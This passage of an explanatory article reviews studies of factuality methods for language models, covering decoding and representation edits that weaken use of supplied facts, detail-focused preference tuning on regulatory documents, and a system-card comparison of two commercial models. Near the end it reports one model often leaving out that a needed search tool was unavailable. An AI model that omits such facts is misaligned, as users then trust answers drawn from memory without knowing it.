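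The methods included DoLa and ITI. Contrastive decoding compares a large model's next-token predictions with a smaller model's, and ICD compares a model with a version of that model made to hallucinate. TruthX edits the model's internal representations in a "truthful" direction.

The prompts contained false facts and questions that depended on them. One prompt, for instance, included the claims that Stan Lee created the television show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German. The model then had to name the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. It would answer "German" if it followed the prompt and "English" if it relied on memory. Each prompt also contained worked examples of the task.

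The last three columns show how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave the answer that followed from the prompt.

| Method | FActScore | 3 examples | 10 examples | 10 examples, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 68.5% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| DoLa | 61.3% | 52.3% | 66.5% | 62.5% |
| ICD | 66.3% | 50.1% | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| ITI | 62.4% | 51.9% | 67.5% | 65.7% |
| TruthX | 65.3% | 26.7% | 32.7% | 26.5% |

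Precision on biographies rose or fell by at most 2.5 points, while accuracy on the supplied facts fell by 14 to 56 points. The 13-billion-parameter model lost 12 to 23 points of accuracy on the supplied facts. Its FActScore rose by up to 7 points, but the two largest gains came with many more refusals, which FActScore leaves out. With DoLa, for example, the share of prompts the model answered fell from 77% to 56%.

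Reasoning slightly helped the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model but hurt it when combined with any of the four methods. Bi and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps gives the model more chances to recall its own version of the facts. In their measurements of token probabilities on 2,000 questions, every method made the supplied answer less likely and the remembered one more likely.

Some of the drop may have other causes, because Bi and colleagues counted badly formatted answers as failures to follow the prompt, and the questions required several reasoning steps. But the drops remained large when they used a procedure that splits each question into simpler ones. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 54.5% to between 22.6% and 39.4%. It is also debatable whether a model should accept a false statement in the prompt, such as that Americans officially speak German. The result matters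 more for documents with correct new information, such as a changed drug dose, but these questions don't test that case.

None of these models had gone through factuality tuning, so applying the result to tuned models is an extrapolation. In the experiment with labelled reasoning, trained models scored higher than untrained ones when both had documents, which is somewhat reassuring. But ordinary retrieved pages often agree with what a model has learned, so a direct test would give a factuality-tuned model and its untuned version the same documents that contradict what they have learned.

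### Preference tuning can also reward careful reading

The direction of any such effect should depend on what the preference pairs reward. FactTune's pairs reward accurate recall, while those in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reward accurate reading of long regulatory documents in the prompt.

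DetailDPO trains a model on pairs of answers that are identical except for one detail, such as a number, a unit, the range of cases covered, a condition, or the choice between "shall" and "should". In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about a hydrogen store operating at 75 megapascals. The document sets the limit at 70, but the untuned model copies the number from the question and replies that the standard allows up to 75.

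Pairing nearly identical answers makes the DPO loss more precise. Every token before the altered detail contributes equally to both answers' log-ratios, so those contributions cancel, leaving only those from the altered tokens and the tokens after them. Liu and colleagues measured the training signal as 3.8 times as strong at the altered details as elsewhere, compared with a ratio of 1.1 for ordinary DPO pairs.

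| Qwen2.5-7B | Details wrong |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 28% |
| Untuned, with retrieval | 23% |
| SFT | 19% |
| Ordinary DPO | 15% |
| DetailDPO | 11% |

Tuning helped more than retrieval in this test, perhaps because the relevant documents were already in the prompt. Liu and colleagues didn't report results for DetailDPO with retrieval, so it's unclear whether the gains from the two add together. Longer documents were still harder for DetailDPO, whose error rate rose from 8% for the shortest prompts to 15% for the longest.

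These results show that preference tuning can make a model use documents more accurately, at least when the errors resemble those in its training pairs. Almost half of the source documents were synthetic, so performance on real regulations is less certain. But the tuned model also made fewer errors than the untuned one on financial filings (15% vs. 26%) and clinical guidelines (14% vs. 24%), although it wasn't trained on either.

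### Why comparisons of commercial models don't settle the question

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by rerunning conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings.

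If Astra's lead shrinks when both models reason for longer, longer reasoning helps Sol more than Astra. That would be consistent with an overlap between the gains from reasoning and the gains from whatever OpenAI changed in training. But the two models may also differ in size, data and other ways, so the comparison can't show what factuality training contributed. The choice of conversations may also favor Astra. If some of the flagged answers came from Sol, the test overrepresents questions that Sol got wrong, and a new model with different weaknesses would look better even if it made as many errors overall.

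OpenAI also tested what the models do when a task needs a search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave out that the tool was unavailable. When this happens, a user who expects an answer based on current documents may get one from memory without knowing it.

Comparing a model's error rates with browsing on and off would show how much browsing helps, but not how much of the remaining accuracy comes from factuality training, even if a newer model did better in both settings. To measure the effect of that training, a laboratory would need to test versions of one model from just before and just after it, each with and without browsing. Outside researchers can do this with open-weight models, but they usually have access only to the finished versions of commercial models.
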